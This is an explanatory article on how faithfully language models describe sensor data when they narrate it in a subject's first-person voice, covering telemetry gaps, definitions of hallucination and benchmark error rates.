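# Faithfulness when language models narrate sensor data in a subject's own voice

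## Sensor records, narrators and the terms used here

*Telemetry* is the stream of readings, such as position, movement, temperature or voltage, that sensors on or near a subject send automatically. The *subject* is whatever the sensors measure, such as a wolf wearing a satellite collar, a potted plant with a probe in its soil, a machine, or a person carrying a phone with motion sensors. Specialists usually read telemetry as tables and graphs, but software can also turn it into prose. This is a form of *data-to-text generation*, the automatic production of text from structured data such as tables, logs or time series. Older systems used hand-written rules, as *Blogging Birds* did to write weekly posts about red kites in Scotland from satellite-tag positions. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words.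 Some also tell the model to write in the first person, as if the subject were recounting its own day.

The "I" of such a text is the *narrator*. The narrator speaks as the subject but is a separate thing. The wolf wears the collar, while a language model elsewhere produces the "I". The choice of pronoun matters because readers make assumptions based on it. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026), a paper on software tools, gives rules for removing first-person pronouns and emotive words from a model's output, on the ground that emotive words presuppose someone who feels. For example, "Unfortunately, the test fails" becomes "The test fails." Designers of sensor narrators mostly want the opposite effect.

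Working systems exist for all four kinds of subject. For animals, a 27-gram collar device called PettiChat sends a pet's sounds and movements to an AI model, according to Xinhua's *China's AI pet translators speak to pets, global buyers with purr-fect pitch* (2026). The dog-owners' site Sidewalk Dog reports that it returns phrases such as "I'm hungry" to the owner's phone. For plants, *Giving Trees a Voice* (Antonov, 2025) describes the Talking Tree, a 150-year-old horse chestnut whose bioelectrical signals, soil moisture and local weather feed a language model that converses with visitors. For machines, *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, which turns a household robot's camera images, joint positions and task plan into a running commentary. For people, *AutoLife* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that generates a journal of the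 day from phone sensors alone, though the sample entries use "the user" instead of "I".

### From a reading to a sentence

The path from sensor to narration is much the same in all of these, whichever pronoun the narrator uses, and it starts with sampling. A sensor takes readings at set moments and misses whatever happens in between; AutoLife collects data for 15 seconds of every minute. A GPS collar turns on at programmed times, scans for satellites and tries to compute its position, and biologists call a successful attempt a *fix*. *Right on track?* (Hofman, Hayward and colleagues, 2019) explains how fixes go missing. The collar needs a clear line of sight to at least four satellites for a reliable three-dimensional fix, and tree cover, terrain, buildings or the animal's behaviour can block it. The stored data must then reach the user by radio, over the phone network or through recapture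 of the animal, and some never does. Devices also break, and animals die or shed them. Across more than 3,000 devices on 62 species, 48% of deployments ended early, half of those through technical failure.

Gaps in the data can also coincide with one particular kind of behaviour. In *Use of anthropogenic linear features by two medium-sized carnivores*, a stationary collar in forest obtained 87.5% of its scheduled fixes, while collars on Tasmanian devils obtained about half. For half of the devils' missing fixes, the collar also registered a temperature above 31.3 °C, which the researchers took as a sign that the animal was in its den. A narrator that fills such a gap with the behaviour recorded before and after it will misreport what the animal was doing.

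A sensor can also work as designed but measure something other than what the narration describes. The same collars recorded the air temperature accurately only 74% of the time. A probe in a flowerpot measures the soil, so any statement about the plant's condition is an inference from that reading.

Software then cleans the readings and computes *features*, summary quantities such as steps per minute, change in altitude or distance travelled. AutoLife discards GPS positions with a reported error radius above 50 metres, and GPS speeds obtained from fewer than five satellites. These rules are sensible, but the language model never receives the data they remove. Thinning the data can also remove whole events, which the model then cannot report. RONAR passes on only selected "key events". Among the settings that removed any frames, the best one Wang and colleagues tested kept about 251 of 1,018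 frames on average and caught 74% of the robot's failures.

Features have biases of their own, and distance is the instructive case. The simplest method joins successive fixes with straight lines and adds up the lengths:

$$\hat{d} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \sqrt{(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2 + (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}$$

Here $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position at fix $i$ and $n$ is the number of fixes. *Scale-insensitive estimation of speed and distance traveled from animal tracking data* explains that the sum is too short because animals seldom walk straight from one fix to the next, and that the shortfall grows the more the path winds. For the three foxes in *Extensive daily movement rates measured in territorial arctic foxes*, hourly fixes gave about a third of the distance that fixes 30 seconds apart gave. Osinga, de Knegt and colleagues (2026), in *Camera traps and GPS telemetry can provide similar estimates*, confirmed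 the bias on simulated animals whose true paths they knew. They also describe how fixes very close together can make the sum too long, because the random scatter in each position adds distance that the animal never covered. A model that receives only a figure in kilometres has no information about these errors.

Many systems next apply a *classifier*, a program that puts a label such as "walking" or "resting" on a stretch of data. It can be as simple as a few rules. AutoLife labels data as walking when the phone registers at least 50 steps a minute at a speed below 1.8 metres per second. The average precision of its labels (the share of assigned labels that are right) was 0.864 on the developers' own data, which they had also used to tune the thresholds, and 0.773 on an outside dataset. When the readings fit several motions, the rules output all of them. A language model then picks the most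 probable one given the location, and the step that writes the journal receives only that one. PettiChat's labels include anxiety and a desire for companionship as well as motion, so the system has already inferred a feeling from the signal before it generates any prose.

The results go into a *prompt*, the text containing the data and instructions that a program gives the language model. *Persona conditioning* is instructing the model to write as a given character or role. *Enhancing IoT based Plant Health Monitoring through Advanced Human Plant Interaction* (Agarwal, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes a talking-plant app whose prompt for a cactus begins "Imagine you are a cactus". *Plantbot* (Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a potted plant on a small tracked robot, where one language model converts soil values into "short, emotive statements" such as "I am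 thirsty." This design requires the model to invent an emotion, because the probe measures moisture.

Prompts can also encourage guesses less directly, through examples. AutoLife's prompt includes sample entries for the model to imitate, and one places the user in a library, "likely reading and researching", which is more than a phone's motion and location data can establish. Omissions from a prompt matter too, because a model given the location fixes that arrived but not the number scheduled has little basis for mentioning a gap.

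The model can draw on far more than the sensor data when it writes. Agarwal and colleagues connected only two sensors in their trial, one for soil moisture and one for air temperature and humidity. When asked how it was doing, the plant's chatbot answered that it was thriving and "feeling hydrated and energized." The moist soil partly supports "hydrated," but nothing in the sensor data supports "energized."

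The best evidence on this last stage comes from data about people. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote 14,922 explanations of unusual days in college students' sensor data. The models often described the unusual day correctly and almost always kept events in order, but they added causes, such as stress or fatigue, that the data could not establish. The study shows that models invent at the writing stage even without a persona, but it did not measure what a persona adds.

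When several models pass text along, their additions accumulate. In one exchange that Masumori and colleagues print, the sensor module reports that the soil is dry. The chat module turns this into "It says it's thirsty" and adds a request for water. The module that controls the robot's movement then produces a decision to move "to absorb more moisture in this humidity." The soil reading has become a motive in two steps, without a second measurement.

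### The wolf by the river

The following wolf is invented, and so are its collar and its words.

The wolf's collar is scheduled to take 48 GPS fixes in 24 hours, one every half hour, but only 42 arrive. The six missing fixes are consecutive, falling between 00:30, when the wolf is on the east bank of a river, and 04:00, when it is on the west bank. The straight-line distances between fixes add up to 11.2 km over the 24 hours. The accelerometer, a sensor that registers changes in motion, shows 5.1 hours of activity. The air temperature is -4 °C. No sensor records heart rate, sound or images.

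All of this together is the *record*: the sensor data, with its gaps and error margins, that the model received for one text. An instruction to speak as the wolf goes with it, and the model writes:

> "I was cold and hungry last night. I walked 11 kilometres, swam the river at two in the morning, and hunted until dawn because my pups were waiting."

The narration reads well, but its parts have different origins. The 11 kilometres come from adding up the straight-line distances between fixes. The figure therefore has the bias of that method, and it includes one line across a gap of three and a half hours when the wolf's route is unknown. The swim at two o'clock falls in the middle of that gap, so the model added both the time and the manner of the crossing. "Hunted" gives a purpose to what the accelerometer recorded only as movement. "Cold" is based on a real temperature reading, but of the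 air rather than the wolf. The pups don't correspond to any sensor data and probably come from stories about wolves, which often include them.

*Faithfulness* means that the record behind a text supports all of its claims, whether or not they are true. If a ranger later found a den with four pups in it, the model's sentence about the wolf would be true in that respect but still unfaithful, because nothing in the record indicated a den or pups.

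A *contradiction* is a claim that the record shows to be false. If the model had written "I never left the east bank", the 04:00 fix would refute it. An *unsupported claim* is one that the record neither supports nor contradicts, such as the one about the pups. Some studies call such a claim "not checkable" or an extrinsic hallucination. "Hallucination" alone is broader, and in the surveys that Zhu and colleagues summarise it covers content that is unsupported by a source, inconsistent with it or impossible to verify from it. Using it for both claims loses a useful distinction, because checking the record can disprove the claim about the bank but cannot settle the one about the pups.

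An *overclaim* is any claim stronger than the record warrants, including a guess stated as a fact. A partly correct claim can also be an overclaim. The record supports the claim that the wolf got from one bank to the other, but the stated time, "at two in the morning", is an overclaim.

The model could have written "I probably crossed some time after midnight." Doubt expressed in the text, through a word such as "probably" or a stated probability, is called *verbalised uncertainty*. Its usefulness depends on *calibration*, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the claims are right. When a well-calibrated narrator gives claims as 80% likely, about 80% of them are correct. If a narrator attaches "probably" to every claim, including those about the river crossing and the pups, readers can't tell which claims are more doubtful.

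*Reader calibration* is the degree to which readers believe supported claims and doubt unsupported ones. A well-calibrated reader accepts that the wolf changed banks but is unsure about the pups. A reader who believes the whole passage is poorly calibrated, and so is one who dismisses all of it as fiction, since the river crossing is in the data. We can therefore ask how far any text of this kind goes beyond its record and whether its readers notice.

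## When a sentence follows from the data

Whether a record supports a claim is a question about inference, and logic has an exact notion for it. A set of statements *entails* a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation in which all the statements are true. Logicians write this as $R \models c$, here with $R$ for the record and $c$ for the claim. A text is faithful if

$$R \models c \quad \text{for every claim } c \text{ in the text.}$$

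In this notation, a claim $c$ is a contradiction if $R \models \neg c$, where $\neg c$ is the negation of $c$. It is unsupported if neither $R \models c$ nor $R \models \neg c$ holds.

Applying this to sensor data first requires two decisions. One is how to turn the readings into statements. Suppose the thermometer on the wolf's collar reads -4 °C and is accurate to within two degrees. The statement "the air was at -4 °C" entails that the air was below -3 °C, but "the air was between -6 and -2 °C" does not. Whether a narrator can faithfully say the air was below -3 °C therefore depends on whether the record includes the error margin.

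The other decision concerns background knowledge. A GPS fix is a pair of coordinates, and nothing about a river follows from coordinates without a map. In practice a checker tests

$$R \cup B \models c$$

where $B$ is the background knowledge that the checker allows. With only maps and arithmetic in $B$, few of a narrator's livelier claims pass. Add "wolves that move at night are hunting" and more of them do. A faithfulness score means little to someone who doesn't know what went into $B$. The natural place to state it is in the guidelines for annotators, the people who label the errors, and researchers often don't publish those. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations. Papers frequently under-reported or omitted the guidelines, along with any measure of how far the annotators agreed.

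### Three earlier schemes

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, test entailment in both directions. They first use templates to turn each item of data into a short sentence. A natural language inference model then estimates whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The text has an *omission* if any fact in the data does not follow from it, and a *hallucination* if it does not follow from the facts taken together. In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub by the riverside, and the text invites readers to bring their kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area. The missing fact that Blue Spice is a pub is an omission, and the claim that children are welcome is a hallucination.

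For the step from the facts to the text in this example, the model assigned probabilities of 0.72 to contradiction, 0.17 to neither and 0.11 to entailment. The right answer was "neither", because a riverside pub can admit children. The mistake doesn't affect Dušek and Kasner's check, which tests only whether entailment is the most probable of the three. It would matter to anyone who used the same model to tell contradictions from unsupported claims.

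Dušek and Kasner count omission as an error because their generator was meant to express every fact. When a generator selects what to mention, they advise checking only for hallucinations, unless the selection is explicit. A wolf's diary doesn't need to report all 42 positions, so the remaining check is whether the text follows from the data, which is what defines faithfulness.

In a survey of hallucination research, Ji and colleagues (2023) classify statements that the source doesn't support, but not omissions from the source. They call a statement an *intrinsic* hallucination if it contradicts the source and an *extrinsic* hallucination if the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

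Thomson and Reiter (2020) have annotators mark errors as incorrect numbers, incorrect names, other incorrect words, "non-checkable" statements, context errors or other errors. A context error is a phrase that misleads because of the surrounding text. These labels show developers what a system gets wrong, such as repeatedly misreporting numbers, so they can act on it. The labels are less informative about how a sentence relates logically to the data, since a wrong number may either exaggerate the data or contradict them.

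### Van Deemter's synthesis

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, compared the three schemes on the same examples and found that they disagree, and that each lumps together errors with different risks. The proposed replacement asks both of Dušek and Kasner's questions and adds Ji and colleagues' question about contradiction. With $R$ for the data and $T$ for the text, there are five possible relations:

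- Match: $R \models T$ and $T \models R$.
- Too weak: $R \models T$ but $T \not\models R$.
- Too strong: $R \not\models T$ but $T \models R$.
- Independent: neither entails the other, and $R \not\models \neg T$.
- Contradiction: neither entails the other, and $R \models \neg T$.

For example, if weather data specify that the temperature is above 22 °C, a system might produce any of four texts.

Suppose the data show that the temperature is above 22 degrees. The text "The temperature is above 21" follows from the data, because anything above 22 is also above 21. But it is too weak, because at 21.5 degrees it would be true and the data false. "Above 23" is too strong. It implies the data but doesn't follow from them, since at 22.5 degrees the data are true and the text is false. "Below 25" is independent of the data, because both are true at 24 degrees, only the data are true at 26, and only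 the text is true at 20. "Below 22" contradicts the data, because no temperature is both above and below 22.

| Text | Van Deemter | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "above 21" | too weak | omission | no error |
| "above 23" | too strong | hallucination | extrinsic |
| "below 25" | independent | hallucination and omission | extrinsic |
| "below 22" | contradiction | hallucination and omission | intrinsic |

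Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the same label to "below 25", which may be true, and "below 22", which must be false if the data are right. Ji and colleagues' labels don't distinguish "above 23" from "below 25". Under Thomson and Reiter's scheme, as van Deemter reads it, all four are incorrect numbers, even "above 21", which follows from the data.

Two special cases bring the number of categories to seven. A text can be true whatever the data are, like "x is Italian or not", which is a degenerate case of being too weak. A text can also contradict itself, like "a veggie steak restaurant" or a narrator's claim that it slept all night and hunted until dawn. Van Deemter puts self-contradictions under "too strong" because in classical logic everything follows from them, including the data.

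For a sensor narrator, then, a faithful text is one that matches its record or is too weak.

### The wolf's claims, one at a time

The scheme is difficult to apply to the invented wolf's narration if each claim is compared with the whole record. A text is too strong only if the data follow from it, and no sentence in a diary entails 42 GPS fixes. Every unfaithful claim would therefore count as independent or as a contradiction, and the distinction between exaggerating a reading and inventing an event would be lost. Comparing each claim with only the part of the record that bears on it avoids this problem, although choosing that part is itself a judgement.

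| Claim | Relevant part of the record | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| cold | air temperature of -4 °C | independent, if it means a sensation |
| hungry | nothing | independent |
| walked 11 km | straight lines adding up to 11.2 km in 24 hours | depends on how one reads the number |
| swam the river | a change of bank between 00:30 and 04:00 | too strong: adds the manner |
| at two in the morning | the same change of bank | too strong: adds the time |
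| hunted until dawn | 5.1 hours of activity in 24 hours | independent |
| because | nothing | independent |
| pups | nothing | independent |

On an ordinary reading, the table contains no contradiction, so a checker that looked only for claims that contradict the data would pass the whole passage.

The river is the easiest case. The two fixes and a map establish that the wolf changed banks, if the error in each position is smaller than its distance from the water and the wolf didn't have time to walk around the river's source. They don't establish that the wolf swam, because it may have used a ford or a bridge.

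A claim about the distance can follow from the record, contradict it, or be unsupported by it. A straight line is the shortest route between two points, so if the fixes are exact, the wolf covered at least 11.2 km. "At least 11 kilometres" then follows from the record, and "exactly 11 kilometres" contradicts it. Most people would understand "11 kilometres" to mean "about 11 kilometres", which is unsupported because the real path can be much longer than the straight lines. If the fixes are scattered, even the lower bound is unreliable. The passage also contains a context error of the kind Thomson and Reiter describe, because it is about last night but the 11.2 km cover 24 hours.

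"Because", which ties the hunt to the waiting pups, would remain a problem even with much better sensors. If one camera had filmed hungry pups at the den and another had filmed the hunt, both halves of the sentence would follow from the record, but the causal link between them would not. Zhu and colleagues often found this type of addition in explanations of students' phone data. The word also introduces the pups as a given, so someone who objects "no, that isn't why you hunted" has still accepted that there are pups. Linguists call a claim taken for granted in this way a *presupposition*, and a checker who lists only what the sentences assert will miss it.

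### Vague words, metaphors and good guesses

Entailment works best on claims with sharp boundaries, which "cold" lacks. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 °C, and suspects that automatic inference may be unable to answer this. Dušek and Kasner ran into the problem when their model rejected "cheap" for a price range under £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant that the data listed as not family-friendly. "Cheap" is surely a fair paraphrase, but "adult-only" is more doubtful, since a restaurant can be a poor choice for families and still admit children.

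A developer can deal with vagueness by putting a threshold into $B$. If a weather service defines "warm" in its bulletins as above 20 °C, the word follows from any reading above that temperature. First-person narration makes this harder. Readers can apply a human standard to "It was cold last night", but "I was cold" calls for the wolf's standard, and a threshold for an animal in winter fur would need evidence about wolves that an air thermometer cannot provide.

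A checker that reads metaphors literally can flag accurate sentences as errors. Van Deemter gives the example of a report of "wall-to-wall sunshine" on a sunny day, which English speakers would read as accurate even though there are no walls in the data. The checker therefore has to translate the metaphor into a literal claim and test that claim, which may still fail. "I flew across the valley" is literal in a red kite's diary, but in a wolf's it means "I moved fast", which needs speed data to support it. Some metaphors have several possible translations. Saying that a tree "drank deeply" after rain might mean that the soil was wet, that water rose in the trunk or that the tree was satisfied, and a moisture probe supports only the first.

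A text can mislead even when every sentence follows from the record. Listeners infer more than the words state because they assume the speaker is being relevant and suitably informative. The philosopher Paul Grice called such an inference an *implicature*. Take the sentence "At half past midnight I was on the east bank, and then I crossed the river." Both halves follow from the wolf's fixes, but most readers will think the wolf crossed almost immediately, when it may have waited three hours. Van Deemter wants checkers to count such inferences as part of the text.

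Silence has implicatures as well, and they bring omission back in. If a forecast does not mention a hurricane, van Deemter points out, people conclude that none is coming. Similarly, a diary that runs smoothly from midnight to dawn gives the impression of a wolf under continuous observation, although six fixes are missing. So a narrator may leave out most of the record, but it cannot safely leave out the gaps. (Whether a narrator can lie, or tell half-truths, is a question for the discussion of who "I" is.)

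The hardest case is a claim that the data make probable but do not entail. Van Deemter reports such claims from a pilot study in which domain experts applied the logical scheme to commercial advertisements. Some of the generated text added information that was missing from the input but highly probable given it. Van Deemter asks whether these additions are hallucinations but does not answer.

A tempting answer is to relax the definition and accept any claim whose probability, given the record, exceeds some threshold such as 0.9. This is closer to how people use evidence, but it has two costs. Entailment is safe to accumulate: if the record entails each of ten claims, it entails all ten together. Probability isn't. Ten independent claims that each have a 0.9 chance of being right have a joint chance of only

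$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

so a diary in which every sentence passes will more often than not contain a mistake.

The threshold also ignores where the probability comes from. Suppose that nine in ten adult female wolves in some region have pups in May, and that the collar is on one of them. "My pups were waiting" then starts with a good chance of being at least half right, but the night's readings contribute nothing to it. The claim would be just as probable if the collar had been switched off. A sensible extra condition is that the record should raise the probability of the claim:

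$$P(c \mid R) > P(c).$$

The sentence about the river crossing easily meets this condition, but the one about the pups doesn't. The condition doesn't specify how large the rise must be, so a developer who adopts it still has to choose a standard.

It is cleaner to keep entailment as the standard and reword the sentence. "I crossed the river, probably by swimming" makes a weaker claim than "I swam", and a record together with facts about the river and about wolves might support it. Some annotation rules already treat hedged claims more leniently. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on question answering by language models, annotators labelled an unsupported claim as a hallucination when the model presented it as fact. They counted a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. Those annotators had verified answers to compare with, but the same distinction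 applies to a narrator's guesses.

### Faithfulness and truth

Van Deemter says explicitly that the logical scheme does not depend on whether the output is true in the real world. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) contrasts this scheme with a definition by Kalai and colleagues, who call hallucinations "plausible falsehoods". By that definition, the sentence about the pups is not a hallucination if the wolf has pups. *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, separates three kinds of hallucination: output that diverges from the user's input, output that conflicts with established world knowledge, and output that contradicts what the model generated earlier.

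A narrator can also be faithful but wrong, as when it repeats one of the faulty air temperatures from the Tasmanian devils' collars. A more careful wording, such as "my collar read -4 °C", avoids the error because it is a claim about the instrument, though few designers would want a whole diary in that style.

One could object that readers care about truth, so a checker who strikes out a true sentence doesn't help them. The researchers in van Deemter's pilot study partly accepted this view. When an advertisement praised a place's "amazing atmosphere", they encouraged annotators to let it pass because a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove it false in court. Van Deemter concedes that annotators are then judging whether the output is likely to be true, rather than whether it follows from the input.

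That leniency is more appropriate for advertising than for narrating a wolf's collar data. A customer can visit the restaurant and judge the atmosphere, but the wolf's readers can learn about its night only from the collar data. A correct guess is also correct only by luck. The model could write the same sentence about another wolf with identical readings and no pups, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two animals. If the operators know about the pups from field notes, they can add the notes to the record, and the claim about them will then follow from it.

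There is a similar gap between the record a model receives and the full sensor data. Suppose the model receives only the day's total distance and writes that the wolf crossed the river. The stored location fixes would confirm the crossing, but the model never had them. A study that checks narrations against the full data will score the sentence as correct, even though the record doesn't support it. Anyone comparing error rates needs to know whether the checkers used the record or the full data.

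The logical relation between a sentence and the data does not show how harmful an error would be. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, criticises datasets that treat hallucination as yes-or-no. In a summary of a medical consultation, a false report that the patient was vomiting could lead to inappropriate care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. Van Deemter regards the scheme as the topic-independent part of a fuller analysis, and admits that it ignores how much a text adds and whether the addition is relevant. Under the scheme, "The cat is on the mat" is as independent of the restaurant data as "x is a veggie restaurant". When a model narrates sensor data, an invented "hungry" is harmless in a story about a wild wolf, but in a narration from a pet's collar it may get the animal an extra meal.

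### The scheme in annotators' hands

A definition this exact is useful for measurement only if people or programs can apply it. In *A Logic-Based Approach to Hallucinations in Data-to-Text NLG*, Calò, Mahamood and colleagues (2026) tested whether human annotators and language models could apply the seven categories in two data-to-text domains. They concluded that the framework is applicable, but the results varied significantly between the domains, and human and model judgements diverged.

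*Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, Calò's doctoral thesis from June 2026, has a chapter on the same framework. Calò reports more bluntly that human annotators reached "only low to modest accuracies", depending on the domain. The models showed potential for the task, which would make large-scale annotation possible. One of the domains was text generated from logical formulae, which are as precise as an input can be. Text generated from sensor data with gaps and error margins is unlikely to be easier to annotate.

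In *Halluscoring 2026*, by contrast, two annotators labelled the answers of 17 models and agreed almost perfectly, with Cohen's kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1). These figures can't be compared directly with accuracy, because two people can agree on a wrong label. But the tasks also differ, which probably matters. The *Halluscoring* annotators compared an answer with a verified one, whereas an annotator using the logical scheme has to work out what follows from what, in both directions, and decide how to read each vague word.

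Human labels can be poor even on simpler tasks. When Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 cases in which their program disagreed with crowdsourced ratings of short factual texts, they agreed with the program in 42. The raters tended to mark down accurate texts that were ungrammatical or badly organised. Raters might also mark up inaccurate texts that read well, such as a fluent first-person diary, but Dušek and Kasner did not test this.

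Annotators of sensor narrations don't need to check whether the data follow from the text, because a diary need not express its whole record. They therefore need only three labels: supported, contradicted and unsupported. Choosing among three should be easier than choosing among seven, but annotators would still need written guidance on how to read "cold" and the 11 kilometres.

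## How often models misstate the data they describe

Error rates for ordinary third-person text are the baseline for judging whether first-person narration adds errors. If a model writes a diary from a wolf's sensor data and makes three mistakes, we can't attribute them to the first-person voice without knowing how many a third-person report of the same night would contain.

In an early study of errors by large language models, Kasner and Dušek (2024) collected fresh data from public online sources in five domains and prompted three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, to write about each item. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, a rough measure of its size. The texts were generally fluent, but 76 to 86% contained at least one error.

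### The same test in 2026

In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) reran the experiment with newer models on the same five kinds of data. Each model described about 100 test inputs per domain, given an instruction but no examples. Two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each text against the data and listed the erroneous phrases, each with one of four labels. "Incorrect" phrases contradict the data, and "not checkable" phrases make claims the data doesn't support. "Misleading" phrases invite a false reading without being strictly false, and "other" covers poor style and irrelevant remarks.

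These are GPT-5.1's counts of errors per text, with the share of texts that had at least one error in brackets:

| Data and type of text | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic facts, description | 0.12 (11%) | 0.45 (33%) | 0.74 (46%) |
| Ice hockey results, match summary | 0.37 (26%) | 0.63 (47%) | 1.38 (73%) |
| Weather series, five-day forecast | 0.76 (49%) | 2.53 (92%) | 6.10 (99%) |
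| Phone specifications, description | 1.05 (57%) | 0.49 (34%) | 1.22 (71%) |
| Health statistics over time, caption | 0.53 (38%) | 0.99 (61%) | 2.11 (87%) |

Averaged across domains, 36% of GPT-4.1's texts had an error, compared with 53% for Qwen3-32B and 75% for Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest model's error rate is roughly that of models four times its size in 2024, though the two studies used different judges. The GPT-4.1 results need some caution because Song and colleagues report no Gemini scores for them, which leaves another OpenAI model as the only judge.

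All three are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so a narrator built on one of those stronger models would probably misstate its data less often. The smaller sizes still matter for an app that has to run cheaply or on the device.

### Why weather was the hardest

A model can describe a person or a place by going through the facts one by one, but for a weather report it has to summarise a series of forecasts several hours apart, each with a temperature, pressure, cloud cover, wind and sometimes rain. It has to work out which readings belong to which day and what overall weather they describe. Song and colleagues attribute the poor scores to this summarising step.

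In one of the printed reports, the model describes the weather correctly but gives the wrong date. The data for a place in Florida show 7.46 °C and overcast skies at 18:00 on 3 January, but the text assigns both to "the following day".

Longer texts have more room for errors, so counts per text can exaggerate the differences between domains. Adjusted for average length, Qwen3-1.7B makes about 4.8 errors per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) on weather, about 4.0 on the health statistics, about 2.2 on hockey and encyclopedic facts, and about 1.0 on phones. Qwen3-32B also has its highest error rates on weather and the health statistics. The data in these two domains are time series, like most sensor records.

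The phone descriptions had a different kind of error. Of GPT-4.1's 1.05 errors per description, 1.04 were "not checkable". Song and colleagues suspect that models learned a good deal about consumer devices in training, and GPT-4.1 may have added some of that knowledge. By contrast, 5.06 of Qwen3-1.7B's 6.10 errors per weather report were incorrect facts. A model narrating a wolf's sensor data faces both difficulties, because its input is a time series and its training data includes many stories about wolves.

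### What further training changed

Incorrect facts and unsupported claims also respond differently to training. The next table gives GPT-5.1's counts per text, averaged over the five domains:

| Model | Incorrect | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 0.90 | 0.05 |

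Going from the small Qwen3 model to the large one removes two thirds of the incorrect facts but only a third of the unsupported claims, and GPT-4.1 makes slightly more unsupported claims than Qwen3-32B. In Gemini's counts, however, both kinds of error fall by roughly half between the small model and the large one. Those counts don't support the idea that stronger models stop misreading data but keep inventing claims.

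Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on WebNLG, a collection of about 40,000 small sets of facts paired with sentences people wrote to express them. None of it concerned weather or phones. Unsupported claims fell by about three quarters by both judges' counts, while incorrect facts fell by a fifth by GPT-5.1's count and two fifths by Gemini's. Because both judges found the same pattern, it seems fair to say that adding unsupported claims is largely a matter of style, which plain examples can change, while misreading a series has more to do with limited ability.

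 Asking for a lively first-person diary might bring the habit back, a possibility that belongs with the effects of personas.

Fine-tuning the small model in the same way made its weather reports worse. They grew from about 126 tokens to 767 on average, with 16.66 errors each. Song and colleagues had more success with *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from texts that a large "teacher" model has written. The teacher, usually the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, described about 100 inputs per domain and many altered copies of them, some with parts removed and others with values swapped. The student then trained on these descriptions. Adding altered copies helped more than collecting 500 real inputs, perhaps because the shortened copies were easier for the teacher to describe.

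With the best variant for each domain, the student's errors per text fell from 0.74 to 0.10 on encyclopedic facts, from 1.38 to 0.03 on hockey, from 1.22 to 0.65 on phones, from 2.11 to 0.36 on health statistics and from 6.10 to 2.01 on weather. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because Song and colleagues chose the variants partly by the same scores. By Gemini's count, errors on weather fell less, from 7.19 to 4.33.

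### Numbers and times in captions

*CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) tested the captions models wrote for time series from public datasets on subjects such as border crossings, crime and road injuries. A model received the numbers, a line plot, and details such as the units and the place. To create reference captions for comparison, people rewrote 1,746 drafts by four language models.

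One of the scores, numeric fidelity, measures how many of the numbers in the human-edited caption, excluding dates, appear in the model's caption (weighted 0.7) and how accurate they are (weighted 0.3). Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.757 out of 1, GPT-4o 0.739 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.669. Open models ranged from 0.508 to 0.745 before extra training. Training on machine-written captions raised one of them, Idefics 2, from 0.514 to 0.748.

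These scores are closer to a measure of whether a model picked the same facts as a person than to an error rate, because a caption that cites different but correct numbers loses points.

Another of the benchmark's measures does test correctness. It checks the mean, maximum and minimum that a caption gives for the series, and counts each as right if it is within 5% of the true value. GPT-4o was right about the maximum 99.8% of the time and about the mean 92.1% of the time. For the open model QwenVL, the figures were 78.8% and 49.6%. When QwenVL wrote code to do the calculations, they rose to 99.2% and 98.5%.

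These models evidently find the largest number in a list more easily than they average the list, and software can do either. When Zhou and colleagues generated captions for training, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the correct statistics in its prompt, and a manual check of about 2,900 captions found more than 98.6% factually correct. A developer who wants a wolf's average speed in its diary should therefore have software calculate it before the model starts writing.

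Models had more trouble with times. In a multiple-choice test, they had to pick a series' value at a given moment, and on long series they did little better than guessing. When the series had only six values, supplied as text, eight models chose correctly between 33% and 57% of the time. GPT-5.1, the main judge in Song and colleagues' study, scored 47%. Zhou and colleagues had removed from the test the questions that another model could answer, so models should do better on ordinary lookups. But the misdated 7.46 °C is the same kind of mistake, and a model has many chances to make it in a diary that often gives times, such as "at two in the morning".

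Neither measure would detect an invented explanation. A caption saying that border crossings fell to 1,200 "because travellers were afraid" could get full marks for the number even if the model had invented the reason.

### Movement data from the wrist

*MotionTeller* (Zhang, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a sensor narrator, because its input comes from a device worn on the body. The data came from wrist accelerometers worn by 7,769 participants in a US health survey. Seven days per person gave 54,383 daily records, each with one movement value per minute, and GPT-4o wrote a description for each record. Because their hardware was limited, Zhang and colleagues used only one day per person for training and evaluation, or 7,769 pairs of records and descriptions.

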